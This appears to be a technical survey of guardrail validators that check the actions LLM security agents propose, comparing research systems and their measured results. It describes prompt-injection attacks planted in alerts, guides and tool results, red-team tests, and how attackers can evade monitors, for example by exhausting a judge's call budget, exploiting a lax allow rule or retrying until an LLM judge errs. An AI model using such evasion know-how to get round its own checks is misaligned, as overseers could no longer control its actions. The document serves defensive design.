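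To test the safety checks, Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed 78 recorded model outputs. The validator allowed 77 and denied one that would have added three copies when the limit was one. It also rejected all 11 adversarial inputs, which included unknown actions, excessive amounts, malformed text and missing fields.

The 77 acceptances mainly show that the models could follow the format, since they were doing their ordinary task with no attacker interfering. The adversarial set is small, and the inputs that Habibi and Leon-Garcia describe all broke a rule about form, vocabulary or size. A proposal within the budget can still name the wrong service, so they added a separate check that compares the proposal's target with the service that the evidence identifies as the bottleneck. If the two differ, the check rejects requests to add copies or processor time.

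A cap on each action also doesn't limit the total effect of several actions. Ten requests for one extra copy each add up to ten copies, so the system also limits how many interventions can run at once and suppresses duplicates.

### From the record back to a command

A canonical action can't run by itself, because Windows, Linux and macOS need different commands for the same block. Koutidis and colleagues use templates to turn the action into a command for each operating system. Because the templates supply the syntax, an attacker who influences the model can't change it. If the model wrote whole commands, an attacker's text could reach the command interpreter if the text filter missed it just once.

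If the template is correct and the argument check is strict, the final scan of the finished command should find no violations. If it finds one, the system stops the command and reports the violation, which gives the operators a reason to look for a fault in the earlier steps.

In a live red-team exercise, Koutidis and colleagues attacked their own system to find its weaknesses. They inserted malicious instructions into one of the alerts about repeated logins, and the agent still chose the right action and address. A check of form could detect only one of the agent's two mistakes, the wrong process target, because the response to the stolen account was valid in every field. Every proposal awaited manual approval, so the exercise didn't show how the system behaves when it carries out approved actions automatically.

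A closed list also restricts useful work. The six intents mostly cover containment actions, such as blocking and quarantining. To install a security patch or restore an earlier configuration, an operator must extend the list or have a person approve the step.

### A block that includes the company's own gateway

Suppose an attacker at 203.0.113.7 is guessing passwords, and the triage agent proposes "Ban 203.0.113.7/16 forever". An IPv4 address is 32 bits, written as four numbers. The suffix "/16" means only the first 16 bits matter, so the ban would cover every address that begins with 203.0. The standard form of this range is 203.0.0.0/16. It contains 2^(32−16) = 65,536 addresses, including the company's own internet gateway, 203.0.113.254. The agent probably meant 203.0.113.7/32, which is a single address.

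A check on the original text could easily miss the problem, because the text matches the usual pattern for an address with a suffix and a search for the gateway's address finds nothing. The size of the block becomes clear only when the validator works out which addresses the text covers.

Most of the normalisation is simple. "Ban" becomes "block network", and "forever" becomes "no end time". The address is ambiguous because the text identifies both a single machine and a range of 65,536 addresses. A strict validator rejects it, as Python's standard library does by default when a program parses the text as a network. A more lenient validator follows the networking convention and produces 203.0.0.0/16. It can then check the range against a maximum block size and the list of protected addresses, and either check would stop the action.

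Both approaches are safe as long as those rules exist. A lenient validator without them would approve a correctly formed action that cuts the company off from its own gateway.

### Rewriting and narrowing

A third approach is to replace the range with 203.0.113.7/32 and continue. This changes the request, because narrowing the range removes part of the proposal's effect, whereas rewriting a proposal preserves its meaning and so leaves the executor's effect the same.

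| Change | Type | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Ban" becomes "block network" | Rewriting | None |
| "Forever" becomes "no end time" | Rewriting | None |
| 203.0.113.7/16 becomes 203.0.0.0/16 | Rewriting | None; both denote the same 65,536 addresses |
| 203.0.0.0/16 becomes 203.0.113.7/32 | Narrowing | The firewall no longer blocks 65,535 of the addresses |
| "No end time" becomes "24 hours" | Narrowing | The block expires after a day |

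N can be deterministic and idempotent and still narrow an action. For example, a function that always replaces a range with the single address in the text gives the same result every time, and applying it again changes nothing. N must therefore also preserve the action's meaning. If the policy permits narrowing, the validator should apply it as a later step, log the original action, the narrower one and the rule that caused the change, and report the change to the triage agent.

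Without that report, the agent may wrongly believe that the whole range is blocked. If it intended to block the range because the attacker was using many neighbouring addresses, it will assume that the attack has stopped and may dismiss new alerts from those addresses. A smaller action also isn't always safer. Isolating five of ten infected machines may warn the attacker, who would still control the other five.

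Silent repair also hides the cause of a mistake. The "/16" might come from a faulty prompt that adds the same suffix to every address, or from a log entry that an attacker wrote to make the company block itself. If the validator quietly corrects each case, the operators see only normal blocks and have no reason to investigate.

A validator could also correct the wrong process target in the red-team exercise by searching the log for a process number and substituting it. The command might then work, but nobody would learn that the agent had read the wrong field, and the target would have come from text that an attacker can influence.

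In Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system, the validator denied a model's request for three copies rather than reducing it to one. The system does silently correct the namespace, the section of the cluster where an action should apply. When Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed recorded situations, they found that the models sometimes invented a namespace, and they traced the problem to situations that omitted it. The live executor ignores the model's value and uses the one in its own configuration. This keeps the action in the right place, but an invented namespace causes no refusal.

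## How does the validator allow, change, escalate or refuse an action?

The validator runs several checks on the canonical action and follows the strictest result. It can allow the action, change it, escalate it or refuse it. A change narrows the action, and an escalation asks a person to decide. As a formula:

D(a, s, P) = max(c₁(a, s, P), c₂(a, s, P), …, cₙ(a, s, P))

Here a is the canonical action, s is the system's current state, P is the policy, and each c is one check. The verdicts, from most lenient to strictest, are allow, change, escalate and refuse, and "max" picks the strictest.

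The state includes facts such as how many copies of a service are working, which accounts belong to administrators, and what the executor did in the past hour. Whether an action is safe can depend on the state. Restarting one of four copies of a web service is routine, but restarting the only working copy takes the website offline.

### Combining several checks

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines checks this way in a framework for systems with one or more agents. Its verdicts are allow, reflection, confirmation and block, and the strictest one applies when checks disagree. Confirmation pauses the action until the user approves it. Reflection gives the agent advice without stopping the action, so it suits only mistakes that someone can undo. Ordinary code can pick the strictest verdict, so the system doesn't need another model to settle disagreements.

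Across six benchmarks, the framework reduced the share of successful attacks by between 71.5% and 86.3%, depending on the agent's model. These figures measure the combined effect of all its safeguards, so they don't isolate the effect of the ordering.

Under this rule, the order of the checks doesn't affect the verdict, and a new check can make a decision stricter but never more lenient. The drawback is that false denials add up. If five checks each wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

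When the validator changes an action to a narrower one, it must run all the checks again, because the first results apply only to the original action. If two checks set different limits, the new action must stay within both.

The validator treats a check that crashes or times out as a refusal. If it ignored the failure, an attacker could bypass a check by overloading it. But in security operations a refusal can also do harm, because an attack continues if a fault stops the validator from approving the action that would block it. The validator should therefore alert an operator whenever a fault, rather than a rule, causes a refusal.

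Suppose a triage agent proposes three actions during an intrusion. The validator checks each action against two sets of rules, one about operations and one about the system's state. It also uses a language model, called an LLM judge, to assess whether the evidence supports the action.

| Check | Restart all four copies of the web service | Disable the administrator "m.silva" | Delete the store of login logs |
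|---|---|---|---|
| Operation rules | Allow: restarts are routine | Escalate: the account belongs to an administrator | Refuse: no automated deletion of security logs |
| State rules | Change: restart only one copy at a time | Allow: two other administrators have working accounts | Escalate: the latest backup is a week old |
| LLM judge | Allow: the service has stopped responding | Allow: the logins suggest a stolen password | Refuse: the judge timed out |
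| Verdict | **Change** to a restart of one copy | **Escalate** to a person | **Refuse** |

The validator narrows the first proposal to one copy, reruns the checks and approves the result. It also reports to the agent that three copies are still waiting. It escalates the second proposal to a person even though the judge rates the evidence as convincing, because a lenient verdict can't override a stricter one. If "m.silva" were the only administrator with a working account, a state rule should refuse the action, since nobody could reverse it.

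The agent proposed the third action because the disk was full. Deleting the logs would free space but also destroy evidence of the intrusion. The operation rule refuses the action regardless of the judge's output, so the timeout does not affect the decision.

### What each kind of check can decide

A check can be a fixed rule, a classifier or an LLM judge. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as safe and unsafe.

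| Kind of check | What it can decide | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Questions about recorded facts, such as whether an address is on a protected list | People must write and update it | It misses cases that nobody anticipated |
| Trained classifier | Whether an input resembles known attacks | Labelled training data | It misjudges inputs unlike its training data |
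| LLM judge | Whether an action fits its purpose and the evidence | A model call for each judgement | It answers inconsistently, or hostile text misleads it |

Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that fixed rules cannot identify some threats. A command that deletes an entire file system is recognisable from its text. But a thief and an engineer fixing a fault may use the same command to read a stored password, so a rule that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer.

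Yang tested this on a set of actions in which most attacks were of the second kind. Hand-written rules judged 48% of the actions correctly. After Yang added rules for cloud systems, accuracy rose to 56%, but it didn't improve for databases, monitoring or the software supply chain. Four LLM judges from two providers scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

The comparison probably understates what rules can do in a guardrail microservice. Yang's rules match surface text, while a validator's rules can check a typed field, such as a request's destination, against a list. Rules still can't distinguish legitimate from malicious uses of the same approved destination.

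Sending every action to a judge can also make decisions worse. In an earlier version of Yang's system, judging every action reduced accuracy to 88.0% and raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the newer version, the judge can override the rules only when the judge's confidence is high. On a separate set of 630 actions, this reduced missed threats from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%.

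Yang also reports that the system never blocked a harmless action outright. This is partly because the judge's objections lead at most to a warning or a review. All the tests used prepared sets of actions, so the rates may differ on live traffic.

Classifiers depend heavily on their training data. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several guard models could identify unsafe tool calls in records of agents at work. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful text, identified 81.3% of unsafe calls in a set where users had made harmful requests. It identified only 21.9% in records from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads during ordinary tasks.

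When GPT-4o judged the tool calls in the AgentDojo records, it flagged every unsafe one, but its overall accuracy was only 55.7%, which implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on labelled tool calls from other benchmarks. It flagged 89.5% of the unsafe calls and about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge better, but the result shows that a model with a high detection rate can still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

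### Four tiers in Parallax

A validator can save time and money by trying cheap checks first and using expensive ones only for unclear cases. Parallax, which Fokou (2026) describes in *PARALLAX*, does this in four tiers. The agent runs in one process, while the validator and the executor share another. Compiled code first blocks any attempt to change the validator's own files. The proposal then enters the tiers:

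- Tier 0 applies fixed rules to the type of action and its target. It checks the rules that deny an action first, then those that demand further checks, then those that allow it. If no rule matches, the action moves to Tier 1.
- Tier 1 runs 37 text patterns and a classifier side by side, and either can block the action. If the classifier suspects an attack but is less than 85% confident, the action moves to Tier 2.
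- Tier 2 asks an LLM other than the agent's own. The LLM must repeat a secret string in its reply. If the string is missing, text inside the proposal may have hijacked the reply, so the validator blocks the action.
- Tier 3 asks a person, and refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes.

If a Tier 0 rule allows an action, the later tiers never check it, whereas a validator that ran every check and took the strictest verdict could still block it. A single mistaken "allow" rule is therefore enough for an attack to succeed, although Fokou writes that an attacker has to defeat all the tiers at once. People need to review "allow" rules as carefully as "deny" rules.

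The commitment to fail closed also has exceptions. An error in any tier blocks the action. But if the classifier's files are missing at startup, the system logs one warning and continues with text patterns alone. Tier 2 has a default limit of 100 calls a day, after which the system relies on the first two tiers. An attacker could try to use up the calls with harmless proposals before sending a harmful one.

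Fokou tested the validator by sending it 280 harmful and 50 legitimate tool calls directly, without an agent. In tests through an agent, three language models had refused all the attacks themselves, with or without the validator, so those tests couldn't show what the validator added.

| Configuration | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default: seven types of action skip the classifier and go to Tier 2 | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
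| Maximum security: the classifier checks every type | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false denials. It had learned to recognise malicious instructions in text, and it misclassified ordinary file contents and emails as attacks. The LLM caused the other four. All three attacks that passed under the default settings were ambiguous actions that the LLM judged acceptable.

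Fokou added rules and 17 text patterns after early tests exposed gaps, then reported results on the refined system. The 98.9% therefore partly measures how well the rules fit attacks that Fokou already knew about. Fifty legitimate actions are also too few to establish a low rate of false denials, because a validator that wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate actions would still have about an 8% chance of refusing none of the 50.

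In Fokou's breakdown of the 280 attacks, Tier 0 blocked 43, Tier 1 blocked 163, the LLM in Tier 2 blocked 73, and a simulated person blocked one. Fokou concludes that the system stays safe with only the first two tiers. But the LLM blocked about a quarter of the attacks, so this is true only if the validator refuses every action it would have sent to the LLM.

### A judge that can only tighten

In Parallax, the LLM can approve an action that the classifier flagged as suspicious. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge less power. The system looks for vulnerabilities in vehicle software and repairs them. Before each step of a repair, fixed rules check that the goal is on a permitted list, the type of action suits the goal, every input came from an authenticated source, and the action writes only to trusted destinations.

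The LLM judge gives a second opinion on one condition, whether the action suits the goal. The condition holds only if both agree:

suitable = (the rules accept the action) AND (the judge accepts the action)

An attacker who fools the judge still can't get approval for anything the rules forbid, so the validator blocks at least as much as the rules would alone. But the attacker could also persuade the judge to refuse a legitimate repair, which would leave a vulnerability in place.

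This arrangement works well only if the rules are fairly strict. If they let the agent disable any ordinary employee's account, only the judge checks whether the evidence justifies disabling a particular one. Stricter rules would limit the damage if the judge is fooled, but the judge couldn't approve any legitimate actions that the rules refused.

Petrovic and colleagues measured how many vulnerabilities the system found in nine pieces of vehicle software. They didn't measure how well the guard judged repairs, so the published evaluation doesn't show how often the judge helps. The case for using the judge therefore depends on the "AND", which limits the harm from a bad approval but doesn't guarantee good judgement.

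### Holding an action until more is known

Sometimes the evidence that separates a legitimate action from an attack appears only later. In an example from *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a programming agent follows an online guide that includes installing a script to run whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Legitimate guides often include such a step, so refusing it would disrupt normal work, but an attacker may have written this one.

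The monitor, Kairos, lets the agent install the script in a temporary copy of the files. When the agent later saves its code, the script starts and tries to send a private key to an outsider. Kairos blocks the transfer and discards the script, so the real files never change.

A monitor that can only permit or stop an action has to decide before it sees any of this. It can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that are broken at a definite point in a sequence of actions, with no way for later actions to repair the violation. "Never block the company's gateway" is a safety property, because the monitor can stop the agent just before the forbidden block.

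Other rules depend on what happens next, and a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions cannot enforce some of them. Suppose a company requires that isolating a machine and notifying its owner either both happen or neither does. If the monitor allows either action first, the other may never follow, and if it refuses both, it blocks legitimate work. A monitor that can hold actions keeps the first one back until the agent proposes the second, then releases them together. A monitor that can alter actions could add the missing notice itself.

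Kairos releases, refuses or holds each action. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to its destination. It holds everything else for a judge, either a person or an LLM. The judge can release or refuse a held action but can't override a rule's refusal. A failed call to the LLM counts as a refusal.

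How the monitor holds an action depends on what the action does. File changes go into the temporary copy. If the agent needs only a confirmation from an outside service, the request can wait while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, the judge has to decide before the request is sent.

In security operations, holding an action works better for deletions and configuration changes than for urgent containment. If the validator held a request to block an attacker's address, the attacker would keep access while the request waited.

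Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the judge. They compared it with a strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Strict version | Not measurably different from Kairos | 42.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The policy provided most of the protection, while holding and judging actions roughly doubled useful work. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of holding from the effect of judging, because the strict version did neither. An LLM that judged each unclear action immediately might have achieved some of the same gain. Hempel and colleagues also ran each setup only once, and they replaced the real file and network controls with an adapter for the benchmark's simulated tools.

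Holding actions caused more trouble on longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate, but those with two or more kept 62%. Later steps often depended on actions that hadn't yet happened.

### What should the agent learn from a refusal?

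The validator should report refusals to the triage agent, as it does narrowed actions, so that the agent doesn't treat a threat as contained when it isn't. When Kairos refuses a held action, it tells the agent which action it withheld and that the rest of the task is still valid. It also asks the agent not to propose the action again unless the task explicitly requires it.

A more detailed reply can help the agent continue with legitimate work. Mou and colleagues used the same guard model to test two responses to unsafe tool calls. One stopped the whole task, and the other returned the guard's analysis so that the agent could try something else. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, about 1% of attacks succeeded either way, but the agent completed 42.8% of its tasks with feedback and 20.8% when the guard stopped unsafe tasks. The version that stopped tasks had an extra input filter, so feedback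 may not explain the whole difference.

The content of the feedback also affected safety. In a test with another agent, 86.5% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 26.0% when the guard returned only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it returned its full analysis. This benefit depends on the agent following the advice, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't. A guardrail microservice blocks a refused action regardless of how the agent responds to the explanation, so feedback mainly affects how much legitimate work continues.

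*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system built around this idea. Its guard is a 9-billion-parameter model that returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse" with an explanation. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document containing hidden instructions to email the document to a stranger. If the agent plans to do both, the guard returns "update" and identifies the email as the part to drop. The agent then submits a new plan, and the guard checks it again.

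The guard allows up to three rounds, after which the task ends without running the action. In 93.4% of 1,885 cases, one revision was enough to reach a final answer.

The next table compares TRIAD with ToolSafe, Mou and colleagues' system, on a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

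| Agent's model | No guard | ToolSafe | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.49% / 1.57% | 10.15% / 15.96% | 6.05% / 61.59% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.17% / 57.72% | 2.89% / 10.05% | 7.70% / 75.14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.72% / 36.39% | 4.73% / 10.18% | 6.08% / 81.25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.43% / 70.42% | Not reported | 11.37% / 72.75% |

TRIAD preserved far more legitimate work, but its lead over ToolSafe is uncertain. In tests by Mou and colleagues on the same benchmark, agents with ToolSafe completed 49% and 58% of tasks under this kind of attack. Sun and colleagues used different agents and adapted the benchmark, which may explain why their figures for ToolSafe are much lower.

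TRIAD's guard model refused much less often after its special training, but revising plans instead also let more attacks through. Averaged over the four agents, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.4% to 7.8%. Completed tasks rose from 26.5% to 72.7%. Many organisations would accept that trade-off for actions they can reverse, but probably not for deleting logs.

Both evaluations used fixed attacks, in which planted text or a harmful request misled an otherwise cooperative agent. If an attacker fully controls the agent, the attacker can also use each reply to search for a proposal that the validator will accept. How much this matters depends on the check. If a rule limits automated blocks to 24 hours, for example, learning the limit only helps the agent propose blocks that the policy already allows.

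An LLM judge is more vulnerable to repeated attempts because its answer may change with the wording. If it wrongly approves a harmful action with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one approval in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5%, that chance is 14% for three attempts and 64% for 20. Feedback that explains each refusal could raise p from one attempt to the next.

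Attackers can also improve without any explanation. Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos against an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds and learned only whether each attempt had worked. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. They treat 8.8% as a lower bound because an attacker who knows how the monitor works could do better.

Normalisation makes this search harder. If two differently worded proposals produce the same canonical action, the validator can reuse its earlier refusal unless the evidence or the system's state has changed. It can also count refusals for each incident and send the case to a person after two or three, so that an agent cannot keep trying until the judge makes a mistake.

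The validator can give the agent more detail about formatting errors than about suspected attacks. Telling the agent that an address is malformed reveals little, because the permitted format isn't secret. When the validator refuses an action under the policy, a fixed code such as "protected target" usually gives the agent enough information to continue with other work, and the full reasons can go to the operators. Fixed codes also avoid the risk that an LLM judge, writing an explanation after reading hostile text, may repeat the attacker's instructions to the agent as if they came from the validator.

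The agent also shouldn't respond to a refusal by proposing something more drastic. In Petrovic and colleagues' system, a refusal makes the next response at least one level more severe. That may help when a mild repair has failed. But if the validator refused a proposal to disable one account because the evidence was weak, disabling every account in the department would need much stronger evidence.

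## How independent must the validator be, and what should it see?

A validator needs context to judge an action, but that context may contain the attacker's text. Suppose an alert reports that someone logged in as "m.silva" from two countries within ten minutes, and the triage agent proposes disabling the account. If the validator uses a language model and reads the raw alert, an instruction hidden in a log line that misled the agent can mislead the validator too. If the validator reads only the proposal, it avoids most of that text but can't tell whether "m.silva" has anything to do with the incident.

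A second model told to watch for attacks may catch most of them, but nobody can guarantee that it will catch them all. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* argues that an attacker can, in principle, defeat any learned method that separates instructions from data by their content alone. The argument also covers "guardian" models that read the same mixture of text as the agent. Fokou makes a similar point about safety rules in an agent's prompt, and adds that an injection can pass from one agent to the next through their output.

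### Violations that the proposal doesn't reveal

Hiding the context from the validator has a measurable downside. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies agents that break company rules because they lack the relevant facts, with no attacker involved. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent finds three files with ordinary names and shares them all. One is a staffing plan that the personnel department had left there temporarily, and only that department and managers may see it. Nothing in the request or the file name indicates the restriction.

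Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky requests of this kind and 60 similar requests that the rules permit. They gave all 120 to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people reviewed all 600 resulting records.

| Condition | Violations in 300 risky runs |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 286 (95.3%) |
| General company rules in the agent's prompt | 122 (40.7%) |
| Separate checker with access to the organisation's records | 24 not blocked (8%) |

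The rules in the prompt helped some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 25% of risky runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. The models had the rules but lacked the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted or which contact had left the company.

The checker, Sentinel, has those facts in a map of people, documents and projects. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the map and tests the result against seven rules. For example, sharing a file adds a link from the file to the recipient, and a rule compares the recipient's role with the file's permitted audience. Sentinel also records what the agent has read. If the agent reads a confidential financial report and then emails a summary to an outside partner, only the email breaks a rule, and Sentinel needs the record of the earlier read to detect the violation.

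Wu and Gong ran Sentinel on the finished records from the runs without enforcement, so its 8% is an estimate of what it would have let through. In 10 of the 24 cases, its output was a request for clarification, which would have given a person a chance to stop the action. They also tested a simple filter that searched the visible text for sums of money and words such as "salary". Across all 600 runs, including violations on permitted requests, the filter caught 122 of 304 violations and Sentinel caught 267. Each raised five false alarms. The filter was much cruder than commercial products, but even a perfect text filter can't detect a restriction that isn't in the text.

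These results show what is possible under favourable conditions. Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and Sentinel's rules, and they gave Sentinel complete records. They also told the agents to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably increased violations.

In a separate test that counted results differently and started at 100% detection, the researchers deleted records at random. Detection fell to 87% when nine-tenths of the records remained and to 52% when half remained. Some records mattered far more than others, and deleting only the best-connected outside contact lowered detection by 23 percentage points. A security team with an incomplete inventory could therefore start by recording administrator accounts, payment servers and addresses that many customers share. The validator should also escalate any proposal whose target is missing from the inventory, because a missing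 record is no evidence that the target is unimportant.

### Between the raw alert and the bare proposal

Designers can give the validator part of the context. Each choice leaves the attacker a different way to influence the decision.

| What the validator sees | What it can judge | How an attacker can still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | Form, size and protected targets | By steering the agent's choice of values |
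| Typed fields from the alert | Whether the proposal matches the incident | By putting false values in the fields |
| A summary labelled by source | Circumstances that no field covers | By influencing the wording |
| Facts it fetches itself | Ownership, importance and current state | By changing the records it consults |
| The raw alert | Everything in the alert | By writing instructions or false claims in it |

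In Chrome, Google uses a model called the User Alignment Critic to check each action that a browsing agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action, with no unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's stated goal. Google concedes that the critic has less context than the agent but says that its job is also simpler. Google Cloud describes the critic as an isolated, high-trust model, partly inspired by Google DeepMind's CaMeL research.

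The browser critic can rely on the user's statement of the goal, because a hostile web page can't change it. A validator in security operations lacks this advantage, because a triage agent gets its goal from the incident, and much of the incident's description comes from the attacker's traffic. The validator therefore needs to see a trustworthy account of the incident as well as the proposal.

Typed fields can give the validator some of the facts behind an alert. Ordinary code can extract the account name, source address, time and number of failed logins from the alert, and the validator can check that the proposal concerns the same account. A field that accepts only a number or an address can't hold an instruction, but its value can still be misleading. Anyone can type "m.silva" into a login page, so finding that name in the log doesn't show that someone has stolen the account. The triage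 agent must not fill in these fields, or the validator will only be comparing two of the agent's own statements.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes the Trinity architecture, which applies the same restriction to the component that can act. A "Planner" with few privileges reads documents, web pages and emails, and can only propose actions. A "Worker" with more privileges carries out the approved actions but never reads the raw material. It receives only extracted fields or normalised summaries, each labelled with its origin. Trusted code outside the language model attaches the labels, so text inside a document can't change them.

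A rule can use these labels without reading the text. In one of Trinity's example policies, an agent whose latest input came from an untrusted source can't read confidential data until the user confirms the step. Trinity doesn't assume that raw material is converted perfectly, because attackers can also target the programs that read PDFs and images. The paper sets goals for a future evaluation, such as blocking fewer than 5% of harmless actions, but reports no measurements.

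Summaries preserve more of the circumstances than fields do, but they also carry more of the risk from untrusted text. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) recommends labelling text by source but warns that labels inside a prompt are not a complete security boundary, because the model processes trusted and untrusted text through the same mechanism. Labels also don't show whether a statement is true.

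Doubts can also disappear as a claim is passed along. The Trinity paper calls this "provenance laundering", in which a speculation in a document becomes a fact in a summary, then an assumption in an analysis and a premise in a recommendation. In triage, "possible password theft, unconfirmed" might become "password theft" by the time it reaches the validator. Pandey and Bhujang's tests on summaries suggest that attackers can cause such changes. One precaution is to link each statement in the summary to an original record and apply the fixed rules to that record. The summary can then help a person or an LLM judge decide whether to be stricter.

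The validator can also look up facts itself. Before it approves disabling "m.silva", it can check the login system to see whether both logins succeeded, and the staff directory to see whether the account belongs to an administrator. The results don't pass through the triage agent. Developers should define these queries in advance for each type of action, because an agent that chooses the queries can select the evidence. The lookups take time, and the validator needs permission to read more systems, which makes it more valuable to an attacker. Read-only access to specific fields limits that risk.

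### A correct calculation from false facts

Fixed rules make a validator harder to persuade, but its decisions still depend on its input. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) presents AAM/5C, a conceptual model for company systems in which one component proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third issues the permission. The deciding component applies deterministic rules to the context it receives, so an agent that falsifies that context gets what Goujon calls "a deterministic and false verdict".

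AAM/5C separates two kinds of information. Attested attributes, such as a server measurement or a record that an agent is in quarantine, come from or are signed by a component other than the agent being evaluated. Self-declared attributes come from the agent and include its intentions, its justification and any score it gives its own plan. Permission may rest only on attested attributes, while self-declared ones can only make the decision stricter.

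In Goujon's example, an agent proposes a discount and scores how well it fits the company's goals. A low score reduces the maximum discount, but a high score never raises it. A missing score counts as low, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it out. The policy also refuses the change if the attested context is at least a minute old. If the "m.silva" case were scored the same way, the agent couldn't get automatic approval by saying it was 95% confident, but saying it was unsure could send the case to a person.

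Attestation shifts trust to whichever component supplies the facts. Goujon acknowledges that an attacker who compromised AAM/5C's security layer, which reports on agents' behaviour, could distort decisions. A signed inventory record can also be wrong, because the signature proves only who wrote it. Goujon reports no measurements, so the case for the rule rests on reasoning alone. The rule is still easy to apply in a guardrail microservice, because developers can mark each input as attested or self-declared and test that no self-declared value ever turns a refusal into an approval.

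### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can describe the validator's process, data, model or owner. A system can have one kind without the others.

| Kind | What the validator has | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Its own memory, credentials and preferably machine | A hijacked agent changes or disables the check | The validator believes the same false text |
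| Data | Sources that the agent can't edit | The agent supplies the evidence for its own proposal | The sources are wrong or out of date |
| Model | A different model, or fixed rules | A weakness of one model affects both decisions | Different models make the same mistake |
| Owner | A separate team for its policy and keys | One person loosens a rule and hides the change | Both teams share a wrong assumption |

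Running the validator as a network service makes only its process independent of the agent. If the service sends the same alert to the same model that the triage agent uses, it will probably repeat many of the agent's mistakes, even though the agent can't tamper with it. Fixed rules inside the agent's process may approve and reject the right actions, but an attacker who controls the process can switch them off.

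Independent ownership depends on how the organisation assigns its staff. In AAM/5C, nobody may hold two of the five signing keys, and whoever writes a set of rules may not audit it. Two people must sign to loosen a rule, but either of them can tighten one immediately. The auditor also checks every quarter whether the validator ever refuses anything, because a refusal rate of zero may mean that it isn't really checking proposals.

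The value of a second check depends on how often it fails on the same cases as the first:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose checks A and B each miss 10% of harmful proposals. If their errors are independent, B also misses 10% of the proposals that A missed, so together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If B instead misses half of the proposals that A missed, together they miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. If they miss the same proposals, B catches nothing that A missed, and together they miss 10%. Each check misses 10% in all three cases, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

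An organisation should run both checks on the same harmful proposals and count how many pass both. This count can still underestimate the risk, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one version that passes both. A check that never reads the attacker's text is much harder to defeat this way, which is a reason to pair an LLM judge with rules that use attested facts.

### Several validators in a telecom network

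*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* proposes more validators for riskier actions. It scores each action on its scope, type, reversibility and effect on important services, as well as on the agent's autonomy and any unusual pattern of recent actions. Low-risk actions run immediately, and medium-risk ones must stay within numerical limits. High-risk actions need approval from one independent validator, and critical ones normally need approval from two out of three.

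An agent can't validate an action it proposed. Each validator uses its own source of information, which may be another model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's state. The system also determines the type of action from its own catalogue, so an agent can't avoid the checks by describing a shutdown as a read-only action.

In the paper's example, an energy-saving agent proposes switching off a mobile phone cell that has no traffic but is the only one in its area that carries emergency calls. With the default weights, the action scores 13 points, exactly the threshold for a critical action, and approval must be unanimous because the cell carries emergency calls. One validator agrees because the cell's load is zero. The other two object, one because no other cell provides emergency coverage and the other because the shutdown would break a commitment on minimum coverage. The system blocks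 the action and notifies the operator.

The two objections came from facts that the agent hadn't considered. Three validators that looked only at the cell's load would all have approved the shutdown, so adding validators helps little if they all use the same data. The proposal requires validators to differ in at least one of three respects: model architecture, source of training data or validation method. This requirement is weak because two models with different architectures can learn the same error from the same data.

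Whether approval requires a majority or a unanimous vote also affects legitimate actions. Suppose each of three validators wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

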